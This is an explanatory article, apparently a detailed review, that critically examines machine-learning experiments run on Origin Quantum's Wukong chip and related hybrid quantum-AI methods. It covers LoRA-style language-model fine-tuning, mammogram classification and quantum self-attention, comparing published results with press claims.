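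The announcement said the team had fine-tuned the model on Origin Wukong. But Kong and colleagues describe using the hardware for inference, meaning an already trained model used the chip while producing its answers. Their main runs used a simulator. The training results have a single column for QTHA, and Wukong is listed separately only in the test scores.

Training on the chip would have been much more demanding, because it requires calculating how the output changes with each trainable angle. For an RY gate, the usual method is to run the circuit with the angle 90° higher and 90° lower, then take half the difference. With 16 such angles, each training example would need 32 circuit evaluations in addition to the original one. CRZ angles usually need more. The experiment therefore seems to show that a trained language model can include results from Origin Wukong in its calculation, which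 is interesting but less than the headlines suggested.

### Training results

Kong and colleagues used Qwen-family models and three datasets. CPsyCounD contains psychological counselling dialogues in Chinese. R1-Distill-SFT and CH-R1-Math contain worked answers generated by versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The training sets had 300, 600, 1,000 or 3,000 samples, all small for fine-tuning.

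Besides LoRA, the comparison includes *QuanTA* (2024), a tensor-based fine-tuning method. The name stands for "quantum-informed tensor adaptation", but only its mathematics comes from quantum physics. Its developers ran their calculations on a conventional cluster at Harvard. QuanTA had 0.73 million trainable parameters in this experiment, while QTHA had 0.30 million on two of the datasets and 0.57 million on R1-Distill-SFT.

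The main measure is the loss, which is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the correct next piece of text. Training loss is measured on the examples the model was trained on. Validation loss is a better guide to what the model has learned because it is measured on other examples. The table lists the validation losses, then the percentage by which QTHA reduced each kind of loss compared with LoRA.

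| Dataset | Samples | LoRA | QuanTA | QTHA | Cut in validation loss | Cut in training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPsyCounD | 300 | 1.606 | 1.512 | 1.434 | 10.7% | 17.8% |
| | 600 | 1.514 | 1.478 | 1.421 | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| | 1,000 | 1.447 | 1.437 | 1.405 | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| | 3,000 | 1.600 | 1.517 | 1.494 | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| R1-Distill-SFT | 300 | 0.182 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 7.1% | 10.6% |
| | 600 | 0.162 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 2.5% | 7.6% |
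| | 1,000 | 0.160 | 0.163 | 0.159 | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| | 3,000 | 0.213 | 0.208 | 0.202 | 5.2% | 7.9% |
| CH-R1-Math | 300 | 0.876 | 0.853 | 0.804 | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| | 600 | 0.788 | 0.791 | 0.767 | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| | 1,000 | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.763 | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| | 3,000 | 0.819 | 0.803 | 0.762 | 7.0% | 7.4% |

QTHA has the lowest loss in every row, and this consistency is the best evidence in its favour. But the "up to 17%" cut in training loss quoted in the paper's summary comes from the smallest sample of the counselling data. The corresponding cut in validation loss is 10.7%, and at 1,000 samples the validation gains on the other two datasets almost disappear.

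Validation loss rises from 1,000 to 3,000 samples for LoRA and QuanTA on all three datasets, and for QTHA on two, which is odd because more data should normally help. Something else probably changed, such as the number of passes through the data or the examples used for validation. QTHA's lead over LoRA is largest in the rows where LoRA does badly, so QTHA may mainly learn faster at the start. The paper compares the methods after the same number of training steps. Training each method at its best learning rate until it stopped improving would show whether LoRA catches up.

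The claimed 76% cut in trainable parameters is correct for the counselling and Chinese maths datasets, but the cut is only 55% on R1-Distill-SFT. The saving in memory is tiny because the cut applies only to the small add-on, not to the 7-billion-parameter model. At 16 bits per number, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes, LoRA's add-on about 2.5 megabytes and QTHA's about 0.6 megabytes.

LoRA could achieve nearly the same cut without new technology. At rank 1 instead of 4, it would have 315,392 parameters, only about 5% more than QTHA. Given what Hu and colleagues found about very low ranks, it might do nearly as well as rank 4. The published comparison doesn't include this version, although it would be the natural baseline for a method promoted as needing few parameters.

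### Test scores, and why the noisy chip came out ahead

The test scores compare the four systems on new material, this time with a separate column for Wukong. BLEU-4 and the ROUGE scores measure how much of a generated counselling reply's wording matches a reference reply. Perplexity is another form of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely continuations.

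| Test | LoRA | QuanTA | QTHA, simulator | QTHA, Wukong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, BLEU-4 | 14.8 | 13.4 | 16.0 | 18.1 |
| Counselling, ROUGE-1 | 39.6 | 37.9 | 40.6 | 42.7 |
| Counselling, ROUGE-2 | 17.2 | 15.3 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| Counselling, ROUGE-L | 34.2 | 33.7 | 35.9 | 37.2 |
| CH-R1-Math, accuracy | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| CH-R1-Math, strict accuracy | 83% | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Perplexity, CPsyCounD | 5.5785 | 5.0758 | 4.8350 | 4.8325 |
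| Perplexity, CH-R1-Math | 2.5235 | 2.4675 | 2.3556 | 2.3550 |
| Perplexity, R1-Distill-SFT | 1.3355 | 1.3306 | 1.3241 | 1.3237 |

All the maths percentages fit a test of about 30 questions, since 25 correct out of 30 is 83%, 28 is 93% and 29 is 97%. If the test had 30 questions, Wukong's perfect strict score is five questions better than LoRA's and two better than the simulator's. Between two equally good systems, a gap of five would still appear by luck about one time in twenty, and a gap of two could easily be luck.

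LoRA beat the simulated QTHA by one question on ordinary accuracy, so its low strict score probably has more to do with the form of its answers than with their correctness. For each system, strict accuracy equals the lower of its ordinary accuracy and another score, AC, which seems to measure whether the answer is complete. LoRA's AC score was 83%. It seems to have reached the right result nearly every time but sometimes given an incomplete answer.

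Surprisingly, the real machine did better than the simulator, which calculates the ideal circuit without the chip's gate and readout errors. Kong and colleagues point out that quantum measurement and a language model's choice of words are both probabilistic. They suggest that the chip's noise may help by implicitly adjusting the model's probabilities and making its reasoning more consistent.

Developers often add random noise during training to stop a neural network from memorising its examples. That noise helps by shaping what the network learns. In this experiment, however, the circuit's angles came from a simulator and the chip's noise was introduced afterwards, so the model couldn't learn from it. Qubits and language models both involve probability, but that doesn't explain why qubit errors should help a model answer maths questions correctly.

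The perplexities suggest that Wukong's 12.5% higher BLEU-4 score is due to chance. On all three datasets, Wukong's perplexity is lower than the simulator's by no more than 0.05%, so the two systems assign practically the same probabilities to the test text. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs of the same model can produce different replies, and one set may happen to match the reference wording better. The two measures are also only loosely connected. On the counselling data, QuanTA has a better perplexity than LoRA but a worse BLEU-4 score. The published tables give one value for each system and no spread over repeated runs. Several runs of each, plus a simulator run with artificial noise, would settle the matter with fairly little effort.

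The exact and noisy versions of the circuit gave nearly identical perplexities, which may also mean that the circuit contributes little to the model. Alternatively, the circuits may have been so small, and run for so many shots, that the noise barely mattered.

### Whether the quantum circuit helps at all

The experiment doesn't include a version of QTHA with only the circuit removed. QuanTA isn't a substitute for that version because it has a different design and more than twice as many parameters in most of the comparisons. QTHA's advantage could come from its tensor network, the way it combines the two outputs, its training settings or the circuit.

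Kong and colleagues' simulator, a classical program, produced the features that gave QTHA its low losses. This contradicts the claim in their conclusion that the circuit generates features classical methods cannot attain. A quantum chip can offer such features only when the circuit is too large to simulate, and these circuits were small enough to simulate.

A later experiment shows how to separate the effects. In *SQUARE*, Roh, Ahn and colleagues (2026) also attached a small quantum circuit, this one simulated, to a language model whose weights stayed fixed. They reduced the model's internal description of a text to a few numbers and loaded those into the circuit as amplitudes.

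Measurement then multiplies the inputs together. With two inputs z₁ and z₂ and a Hadamard gate, the probability of reading 0 is

(z₁ + z₂)² / [2(z₁² + z₂²)].

Expanding the square gives the product z₁z₂, which a linear add-on can't produce. Inputs of 3 and 4 give a probability of 49/50, or 98%. Roh and colleagues proved that every output of their circuit is a simple combination of such squares and products, divided by the overall size of the input. The trainable angles determine which combinations appear. Roh and colleagues describe the circuit as a compact way to specify these combinations and claim no quantum advantage.

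The experiment covered eight tasks, with five random starts each. A circuit with trained angles averaged 75.7% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for one with fixed angles, so training helped. The best classical model, which also used squares and products, scored 73.6%. Another classical model with a matched number of parameters scored 72.7%, and a small ordinary neural network scored 68.2%.

The two-point lead over the best classical rival comes from tasks that suited the method, because Roh and colleagues replaced the original labels with new ones that followed rules about how features interact. Still, the controls let readers identify what the trained circuit added, which is impossible for QTHA. After training, they converted the circuit into ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard tool for neural networks, and it gave the same outputs without a quantum computer. The useful part was a mathematical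 idea from quantum computing that conventional chips could carry out.

### How the numbers changed on their way to the press

Kong and colleagues posted their first version on 17 March 2025, three weeks before the announcement, and a revised one on 27 April. The preprint's page doesn't list a journal, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The first version was evidently easy to miss, since The Quantum Insider's *Chinese Researchers Use Quantum Computer to Fine-Tune Billion-Parameter AI Model* (2025) found no indication in press coverage that the researchers had published a study or planned to.

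Global Times' *China’s homegrown superconducting quantum computer completes world’s first fine-tuning of billion-parameter AI* (2025) gives four main results: 76% fewer parameters, 15% lower training loss on the counselling data, an 8.4% improvement in "training effectiveness", and a rise in mathematical accuracy from 68% to 82%. Only the 76% figure matches the revised paper. The revised paper's largest cut in training loss is 17.8%, which the summary gives as "up to 17%". The 15% figure probably comes from the paper's first version.

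The meaning of the 8.4% figure is less clear. Zhu (2025), in *China's Origin Wukong quantum computer becomes world's first to fine-tune billion-parameter AI*, also calls it training effectiveness, while the Xinhua text carried by China Daily (2025) calls it training performance and says that removing parameters "led to" the gain. None of these sources explains what the team measured. In the revised results, simulated QTHA beats LoRA by 8.2% on the BLEU-4 test, so the 8.4% may well be an earlier value of a test score rather than a measure of training speed or efficiency.

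The revised paper also claims an improvement of up to 17% in test performance, which is separate from the 17% cut in loss. The claim most likely refers to the maths test, where the strict score rose from 83% to 100%, a gain of 17 percentage points, or about five questions. The 68% and 82% scores reported in the press don't appear in the revised tables. Plain LoRA already scores at least 83% there, slightly above the 82% the press reported for the quantum-assisted model.

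Some reports added mistakes of their own. *First encounter*, Ling's article in the South China Morning Post, described the lower training loss as "15 per cent fewer mistakes". Loss reflects the probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text, not the number of mistakes it makes. The largest fall in the paper, from 1.805 to 1.484, means that this probability typically rises from about 16% to about 23%. The article also says the model has 1 billion parameters, apparently from a literal reading of "billion-parameter". The Quantum Insider wrote that the researchers had cut the size of the model by 76%, but that figure applies only to the add-on.

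Each run of the QTHA circuit uses one setting of the trainable angles, and training changes those angles in small steps, as in any neural network. QTHA doesn't explore vast numbers of parameter combinations at once, which is how the company, as relayed in Zhu's article, explains its claim that quantum computing fine-tunes models faster and more accurately. The revised results don't include a training time, so they don't support the claim that it is faster.

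Most of the enthusiastic comments in the press came from people who had worked on the experiment. Global Times described Chen Zhaoyun, who called it "a huge step forward", as a researcher at a Hefei institute. Chen is also the paper's third author. Dou Menghan, who compared the method to fitting a model with a "quantum engine", is another author and a vice president of Origin Quantum.

In April 2025, Quantum Computing Report credited the experiment to the 72-qubit Origin Wukong. In May 2026, the same outlet's article on the launch of the 180-qubit successor listed the fine-tuning of a billion-parameter model as a milestone of the new machine. The company could have repeated the work, but Quantum Computing Report gives no new dataset or score, so the milestone is more likely the old result credited to the new machine.

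Programmers can try a related method on an ordinary graphics processor. VQNet's *Quantum Large Model Fine-Tuning demo*, part of the manual for Origin Quantum's machine-learning library, shows how to attach circuits to the query and value matrices of a language model and gives a download address for the code. Another edition of the tutorial gives the same address but calls the package internal. The example uses a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and at most 1,000 samples. According to the tutorial, the circuit-based method reached the best loss of the three on offer, which "proves" that the approach works. However, the comparison doesn't include plain LoRA, and all three methods have quantum-related names.

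### What other groups have tried

QTHA is one of several attempts to use quantum circuits in fine-tuning, which differ mainly in where the circuit goes. *How Can Quantum Deep Learning Improve Large Language Models?* (2025) compares LoRA and other standard methods with quantum-amplitude embedded adaptation (QAA), which loads a model's internal numbers into a circuit as amplitudes. The comparison uses GPT-Neo, which is much older and smaller than the model in the Hefei experiment. *QCHFT*, in an IEEE journal, presents another hybrid and, like Kong and colleagues, gives as its motive that LoRA's linear corrections may miss complicated interactions between features.

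Quantum Parameter Adaptation (QPA) avoids one of QTHA's biggest practical problems by using the quantum circuit only during training. In *A Quantum Circuit-Based Compression Perspective for Parameter-Efficient Learning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues use the circuit to generate the parameters of a conventional add-on. *Hybrid Parameterized Quantum States for Variational Quantum Learning* (2025) describes how this works for LoRA, where a quantum circuit and a small classical network together produce the entries of A and B. The finished model is an ordinary LoRA model, so its users never wait for a quantum computer. However, the number of possible measurement results doubles with every qubit, and estimating all their probabilities takes a great many shots. *Hybrid Parameterized Quantum States* identifies this as a limitation of the original QPA and offers a version that needs fewer samples.

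*Q-RUN* (2025) runs entirely on conventional chips, but it borrows the way some quantum circuits feed in the same data repeatedly. The paper compares it with LoRA and a variant, DoRA, on judging film reviews and, using a 7-billion-parameter model, on detecting irony. Its developers say that avoiding quantum hardware should make the method faster and easier to deploy.

The closest match to the Hefei experiment comes from the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026) inserted quantum circuits into Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and ran the circuits on a 156-qubit IBM machine. Unlike Kong and colleagues, they report the size of the circuits, the number of shots and how long everything took.

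The team's add-on sits in a single layer, just before the value matrix. It splits a list of 4,096 numbers into 1,024 groups of four and loads each group into the four amplitudes of two qubits. A two-qubit circuit then rotates those amplitudes. Each rotation has six trainable parameters, so the add-on has 6,144, which a conventional computer trained in advance. Measurement gives probabilities, so the software takes their square roots to recover the sizes of the amplitudes. Measurement also loses the plus and minus signs, so the software copies them from the original inputs. The team chose this fix because it worked in tests.

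The add-on lowered the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.877 to 8.752, or 1.4%. An unrestricted classical matrix in the same place lowered it by 3.3%, but had about 2,700 times as many parameters. A LoRA correction with about as many parameters as the quantum add-on would have been a more informative comparison, as with QTHA. Aizpurua and colleagues calculated the 1.4% figure conventionally because running the full text through the quantum chip would have cost too much. They used the chip for a few short answers.

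Two of those answers were to exam questions, one on planetary rings and one on gene flow, that the original model got wrong and the modified one got right. Aizpurua and colleagues had searched for such questions. On the full exam, MMLU, accuracy was practically the same, at 69.5% with the add-on and 69.3% without it.

The experiment ran far too slowly for practical use. Processing the first token took 3 minutes and 6 seconds, even with 64 pairs of qubits working in parallel. A complete run took about 4 hours and 24 minutes to process 83 tokens, or perhaps 60 words. It needed 1,328 circuits, 16 per token, with 8,192 shots each. A conventional processor can do the same job for one token with 16,384 multiplications, in far less than a thousandth of a second.

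Their noise tests also bear on the Hefei result. When they simulated the IBM chip's errors, Llama's perplexity rose slightly, from 8.752 to 8.759. In a separate study with the much smaller SmolLM2 model, perplexity fell steadily as they increased the number of shots from 1,024 to 16,384. In both cases, less noise meant better predictions. With three-qubit circuits, which need 233 basic operations, simulated noise raised SmolLM2's perplexity 35-fold and made its text incoherent. With four qubits, the model produced random tokens. The IBM chip's two-qubit gates have an error rate of about 0.18%, compared with roughly 3% on the 72-qubit Wukong. QTHA loads its data differently and may need far fewer gates, so these results don't apply to it directly, but they make it less believable that Wukong's noise improved the model.

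Aizpurua and colleagues also claim the first full demonstration, on real quantum hardware, of an improved, widely used language model generating text. They cite the QTHA paper under the wrong author's name and group it with work that was limited to simulators, to classification or to small models. That is unfair to Kong and colleagues, who had reported results from Wukong with a model of similar size a year earlier. The Spanish group has a much stronger claim to having documented a hardware run properly than to having been first.

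The researchers acknowledge that a classical computer can easily simulate their two-qubit circuits. They hope that larger circuits can describe huge matrices with few parameters. A circuit of ten qubits and 200 layers would have about 2,000 parameters, whereas their current method would need about 524,000 for a rotation of that size. But a conventional program can store the same 2,000 parameters and easily simulate ten qubits, so saving parameters is no reason to use a quantum chip until the circuits become too large to simulate. By the researchers' figures, today's hardware already fails at three qubits unless someone finds a shorter way to build the circuits.

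## Other machine-learning experiments run on Origin Wukong

Apart from QTHA, researchers have used Origin Wukong to classify mammograms and short phrases and to predict time series. In most of this work, an ordinary program compresses each item to a few numbers, a small quantum circuit transforms them, and an ordinary program turns the circuit's outputs into a classification or prediction. The compression is unavoidable because a circuit small enough for this chip can't take a whole image as input.

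The best documented example comes from Origin Quantum, a hospital in Bengbu and several universities. In *Quantum integration in swin transformer mitigates overfitting in breast cancer screening*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tell malignant from benign areas on mammograms and ran part of it on the 72-qubit chip. The corresponding author is Dou Menghan, the Origin Quantum vice president who also worked on QTHA.

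### From a mammogram to sixteen numbers

The main dataset has 2,601 cases from 1,525 patients in China, all with biopsy results. The earliest 70% of cases were used for training, the next 10% for adjusting settings, and the latest 20% (520 cases) for testing. Another 107 cases from a Portuguese database provided an external test.

The software first crops each mammogram to an area already marked as suspicious and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. A Swin Transformer, a conventional image-recognition network, then reduces the picture to 8 or 16 numbers. In the ordinary version, a small layer mixes these numbers and a final layer classifies the image as malignant or benign. The quantum version, QEST, replaces only the mixing layer with a quantum circuit.

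QEST uses one qubit for each number *x*. After a Hadamard gate, it rotates the qubit about one axis by arctan *x* and about another by the square of that angle. If the machine measured the qubit at this point, the average reading would be

⟨Z⟩ = −sin(arctan x) = −x/√(1 + x²).

An input of 1 gives −0.71 and an input of 10 gives −0.995, so the output levels off for large inputs, much like the squashing functions of ordinary neural networks. Two trainable layers follow. In each, CZ gates link the qubits and every qubit gets a rotation with three adjustable angles. The average reading of each qubit then goes to the final, ordinary layer.

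Four qubits could hold all 16 numbers as amplitudes, but loading them would take a deeper circuit with many two-qubit gates. This encoding also did slightly worse in simulation, so the team used one qubit per number on the chip.

The 16-qubit circuit has 2 × 16 × 3 = 96 trainable parameters, while an ordinary layer that turns 16 numbers into 16 others has 256 weights. The difference of 160 parameters is the 62.5% cut that Xie and colleagues report. The whole network has about 88 million parameters in its standard form.

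### How little of the calculation the chip performs

A Swin Transformer of this size needs about 15 billion multiplications to process one picture. The layer that the circuit replaces needs 256, or about one in 60 million. Simulating the circuit exactly takes more, about 17 million, because 16 qubits have 65,536 amplitudes. That is still only roughly 0.1% of the multiplications the conventional network has already done by that point.

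In this experiment, the chip receives only the 8 or 16 numbers that an ordinary processor has extracted from each high-dimensional image. That makes it hard to accept the claim in the South China Morning Post, relayed from a report by the state-run China News Service, that the quantum computer could process high-dimensional medical images "exponentially faster". Xie and colleagues claim fewer parameters and less overfitting, but not faster diagnosis.

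The team also did not use the chip for training. It trained the network and the circuit together on a simulator, then used Origin Wukong to classify 96 cases drawn at random from the test set. Training on the chip would have taken about 28 million circuits, based on two extra circuits for each of the 96 angles, repeated for about 1,820 training cases over 80 passes. That total excludes the circuits needed to adjust the network in front. At 200 circuits per batch, the cloud service would have had to process about 140,000 batches.

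Others with access to the machine reached the same conclusion. *The Transformer & its Applications to High Energy Physics Problems* (2024), slides from the Institute of High Energy Physics (IHEP) in Beijing, lists Origin Quantum's hardware among its options and describes training a quantum model on quantum hardware as "not feasible" because of noise, loss of quantum states, gate errors and the time required.

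### Four more cancers out of 72

The headline result is a 3.62% improvement in balanced accuracy on the Portuguese cases with 16 qubits, in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of cancers a model finds and the share of benign cases it clears. It rose from 0.774 to 0.802, which is 2.8 percentage points, or 3.62% of the starting value. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of cases:

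| Test | Cancers found, ordinary network | Cancers found, QEST | Benign cases cleared, ordinary network | Benign cases cleared, QEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cases, 8 numbers | 260 of 295 | 257 of 295 | 205 of 225 | 208 of 225 |
| Chinese cases, 16 numbers | 260 of 295 | 263 of 295 | 206 of 225 | 206 of 225 |
| Portuguese cases, 8 numbers | 58 of 72 | 60 of 72 | 26 of 35 | 26 of 35 |
| Portuguese cases, 16 numbers | 58 of 72 | 62 of 72 | 26 of 35 | 26 of 35 |

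The 3.62% is therefore four more cancers found. On the Chinese cases with eight numbers, both models got exactly 465 of 520 right.

Xie and colleagues also compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case. They found no significant difference between QEST and the ordinary network in any of the four tests, and rightly call the two models comparable.

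The argument that the circuit reduces overfitting is weaker. An overfitted model has learned quirks of its training data and does worse on new cases, so the benefit should be clearest on images from another country. But QEST's AUC was slightly higher than the ordinary network's on the Chinese cases and slightly lower on the Portuguese ones. The main evidence is QEST's lower loss on the validation data. The difference was 0.135 with eight numbers but only 0.015 with sixteen, where QEST's accuracy gain was largest.

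The circuit may still have a real effect. Its outputs stay between −1 and +1, which could keep the model from becoming too confident and so reduce the penalty for its mistakes. An ordinary layer with a squashing function and 96 parameters might do the same, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The tuning also favoured QEST. The team tried two ways of loading the data, one to five trainable layers, three sets of gates and three training algorithms, and gave the circuit a learning rate ten times that of the rest of the network. They describe no similar search for the ordinary version. In this search, the chosen design had a balanced accuracy of 0.904 and an AUC of 0.960, identical to its scores on the Chinese test cases. The team appears to have compared designs on the test set, which would make the final scores somewhat too high.

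QEST clearly beat most of the four older methods in the comparison, such as logistic regression and a support vector machine. But these methods could use only 8 or 16 of the 851 measurements, a limit that suits a quantum chip but is unnecessary for ordinary software. The conventional Swin Transformer beat them by about as much as QEST did.

### The chip against the simulator

Of the 96 cases run on Origin Wukong, 57 were cancers and 39 were benign. With eight qubits, the chip and the simulator each correctly identified 46 cancers and 33 benign cases. With 16 qubits, the chip correctly identified 53 cancers and 30 benign cases, or 83 in total, while the simulator correctly identified 50 and 32, or 82 in total.

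Xie and colleagues write that the chip outperformed the simulator, partly because its AUC was about 0.01 higher in both comparisons. A sample of 96 cases is too small to support that claim. The simulated 16-qubit model scored 0.904 in balanced accuracy on all 520 test cases but 0.849 on these 96, so the choice of cases affected the results far more than which machine ran the model.

Noise can also change a classifier's answers without doing much harm. Suppose errors shrink all 16 average readings by 30%. The final layer adds a fixed number to a weighted sum of the readings. The weighted sum shrinks by 30% for every case, so the ranking of the cases and the AUC stay the same. But the fixed number doesn't shrink, so the line between "malignant" and "benign" moves. The model then either finds more cancers and raises more false alarms, or does less of both. The 16-qubit chip result fits this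 pattern, with three more cancers found and two more false alarms.

Even this result was hard to achieve. If each trainable layer links the 16 qubits in a ring, the circuit has 32 CZ gates, and at the chip's average fidelity of about 97%, only 38% of shots would run without a gate error. To reduce errors, the team hand-picked qubits whose connections matched the circuit, which avoided swaps, and left out weak qubits and links. They also corrected for readout errors.

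The circuit also had to be shallow. The chip's reported T2, the time its qubits can hold their phase, is 1.84 microseconds. The machine accepts circuits up to 500 layers deep, but at 30 to 40 nanoseconds per layer, a circuit that deep would take 15 to 20 microseconds, about ten times the T2.

The result is good evidence that Origin Wukong can run a shallow 16-qubit circuit well enough for a trained classifier to keep working. The evidence would be stronger if the team had also compared the 16 average readings directly with the simulator's, because a classifier's yes-or-no answers can stay the same despite sizeable errors in the readings.

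Chen and colleagues used a more careful procedure on the newer 180-qubit machine, for a different kind of learning whose data come from quantum states instead of images. They checked each compiled circuit against an exact simulation. They also shuffled the circuits for all their noise settings together before submitting them in batches of 150 or 200, so that any slow drift in the hardware would affect every setting alike. A medical study could do the same by mixing test cases with calibration circuits.

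### Self-attention on 28 qubits

A 2024 experiment by He, Kan and Xue used more of Origin Wukong's chip, 28 of its 72 qubits. It applied a quantum version of self-attention to text, according to *A Survey of Quantum Transformers* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Self-attention is the step in which a language model calculates which other words matter to the meaning of each word.

An ordinary self-attention model gives every word three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares each word's query with every word's key, and uses the results to decide how much of each value to pass on. In the quantum self-attention neural network (QSANN), small quantum circuits produce the queries, keys and values. As *Learning with SASQuaTCh* (2024) points out, the machine then measures these circuits and an ordinary computer does the attention calculation, so any quantum advantage would have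 to come from producing the three lists.

In this design, the ordinary computer still does the part of attention that takes the most computation, which is comparing queries with keys. A text of 1,000 words needs 3,000 lists but a million comparisons. Several small circuits can also run side by side, so an experiment can occupy 28 qubits without a large entangled circuit.

The usual tests for such models are tiny. The MC set has 130 simple sentences, which the model has to classify as being about either food or computing. This is so easy that it doesn't separate good models from bad. *Multi-Scale Feature Fusion Quantum Depthwise Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2024) reports that most of the quantum models it compared, including its own, classified every test sentence correctly. Its circuits were trained with Origin Quantum's VQNet library on a computer with an Apple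 M1 Pro processor, without a quantum chip.

The RP set, which is harder, has 105 phrases, 74 for training and 31 for testing. The model must decide whether a noun is the subject or the object of the verb that follows. For example, the telescope is the subject in "telescope that finds planets" and the object in "telescope that astronomers use". More than half the words in the test phrases don't appear in the training phrases, but word order is enough to determine the answer.

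*A Survey of Classical And Quantum Sequence Models* (2023) collects earlier results on the two sets. QSANN got 93% of the RP test phrases right, compared with 59% for a classical transformer. A classical recurrent network, an older design that reads words in order, scored 100% on both sets. In the survey's own first run, QSANN got only 64.5% on RP, or 20 phrases out of 31, because the original model ignores the position of the words.

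With 31 test phrases, each phrase counts for 3.2 percentage points. The scores from Origin Wukong and the simulator apparently differed by about that much on RP, so the chip seems to have run the circuits accurately enough for the task. But the test can't show a quantum advantage, because an old and simple classical network can solve it perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about the wider field and see early signs of an advantage on small tasks, but they conclude that most gains so far come from short texts, shallow circuits or specialised problems.

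### Physics data and a two-qubit memory

An experiment on an older Origin Quantum machine, the six-qubit Wuyuan, is a useful comparison because its results got worse on real hardware. *Application of Quantum Machine Learning in a Higgs Physics Study* (2022) used Wuyuan's chip to help separate Higgs boson events from background events at a planned particle collider. The chip measured how similar two events were, and an ordinary program called a support vector machine used these similarities to draw a boundary between the two kinds of event.

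To compare two events, the chip prepares the quantum state for one, applies the other's preparation in reverse, and measures how often all the qubits return to 0. If each event were a single angle on one qubit, the result would be

K = cos²((x − x′)/2).

Identical events give 1, and angles 60° apart give 0.75. The method needs a separate circuit for each pair of events, so 100 events need 4,950 circuits.

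The AUC was 0.925 on a noiseless simulator, 0.894 on Wuyuan and 0.880 on six qubits of a seven-qubit IBM machine. The researchers attribute the losses to hardware noise and chance, and say the chips approach the simulator's performance. Losses like these are expected from noisy hardware, so the small gains reported for Origin Wukong in the mammogram and language-model experiments look more like luck.

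Researchers have also used quantum support vector machines to detect AI-generated images, again compressing each image to fit a small number of qubits. They reported clearly better scores than with a classical support vector machine. A modern neural network, the usual tool for recognising images, would be much harder to beat.

The smallest experiment on Origin Wukong itself was in *Data-driven Quantum Dynamical Embedding Method for Long-term Prediction on Near-term Quantum Computers*, a time-series study that also gave some of the chip's fidelities. It used one qubit for incoming data and another as a memory. Two qubits have only four amplitudes, so the experiment can test whether the method works on a real chip, but not whether it needs a quantum computer.

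### Esophagitis, drug design and the plans for industry

Several other applications have little published evidence. One is predicting radiation esophagitis, a painful inflammation of the gullet that radiotherapy can cause. Congying Xie presented *Pretreatment Radiation Esophagitis Prediction Using Quantum Machine Learning in Esophageal Cancer Patients* at a radiation oncology conference. (This Xie works at a hospital in Wenzhou and did not write the mammogram study.) The conference listing does not include the number of patients or qubits, the hardware or any results.

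A fair baseline for that work is the earlier classical predictor for the same complication that Xie, Yu and colleagues described in *Combined deep learning and radiomics in pretreatment radiation esophagitis prediction*. Running both models on the same patients would show whether the quantum circuit improves the predictions.

The Bengbu hospital and Origin Quantum have continued to work together. In *A Flexible Hybrid Quantum-classical Training Framework of Organ-at-Risk and Tumor Segmentation Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved from classifying mammograms to outlining tumours and nearby organs on CT scans. Doctors need these outlines to plan radiotherapy. Most hybrid models train on simulators, so "hybrid" in such a title does not by itself mean that the work used a quantum chip.

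The South China Morning Post reported that Origin Quantum had worked with Fudan University and other institutions to validate quantum computing for two drug-design tasks, designing small molecules and predicting crystal structures. No available paper seems to describe a molecule studied, the circuit run on Origin Wukong and a comparison with classical methods, so the claim cannot yet be evaluated.

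The plans Xinhua mentioned for hybrid quantum-AI algorithms in electric power, finance and industry are even vaguer. Finance has the most concrete examples. Origin Quantum's cloud site offers two programs for pricing options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price, and a model for detecting anomalies. One pricing program is "quantum-inspired", meaning that it improves a classical simulation and needs no quantum chip. The other uses a quantum algorithm to estimate prices, which is a numerical calculation rather than AI. The anomaly detector is closer to the announced plan, but its listing on a cloud site doesn't show how well it works on real transactions. For electric power and industry, the developers do not appear to have published an algorithm, a dataset or a result from the machine.

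## Whether quantum hardware can speed up AI

The circuits in Origin Wukong's machine-learning experiments were small enough for ordinary computers to simulate, so the experiments couldn't show a quantum speedup. Larger and more accurate machines might do better, and theorists have proved some strong results about them. Most of these results assume error correction, which encodes each reliable qubit in many physical ones, and nobody has built an error-corrected machine nearly large enough.

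### The case for a speedup

Twenty qubits have 2²⁰ amplitudes, so in principle they can hold a million numbers, and a single gate can change all of them at once. 杨 and colleagues argue that this ability to work in very large spaces closely matches what modern AI needs. Zhao Xiang, head of algorithms at the Chinese company Turing Quantum, argued similarly in Shanghai in September 2026. He described quantum computing as essentially multiplication by exponentially large matrices, and therefore highly suited to AI, according to Yicai's *AI是现在、量子是未来！* (2026).

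The best-known algorithm of this kind dates from 2009, when Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd showed how a quantum computer could solve *N* linear equations. The task is to find *x* in

A*x* = *b*.

The machine starts with *b* stored as amplitudes, and a circuit based on A turns them into amplitudes proportional to *x*. The number of steps grows with log *N*, while a conventional computer needs at least *N* steps just to write down *x*. Going from a thousand equations to a million roughly doubles the quantum work and multiplies the conventional work by at least a thousand. Fitting a simple model to data involves solving equations like these, so the algorithm, known as HHL, prompted much research on quantum machine learning. HHL requires that each row of A have few nonzero entries, that small changes in *b* not change *x* too much, and that the machine have a quick way to load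 *b*.

Researchers have since designed similar algorithms for transformers, the networks behind language models. Of the 28 papers on quantum transformers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, four use quantum linear algebra, which could in theory give an exponential speedup but needs error-corrected machines. The other 24 use trainable circuits, which can run on today's chips but offer no such theoretical speedup. The experiments on Origin Wukong in Hefei also used trainable circuits, so they are not small versions of the algorithms that might be exponentially faster.

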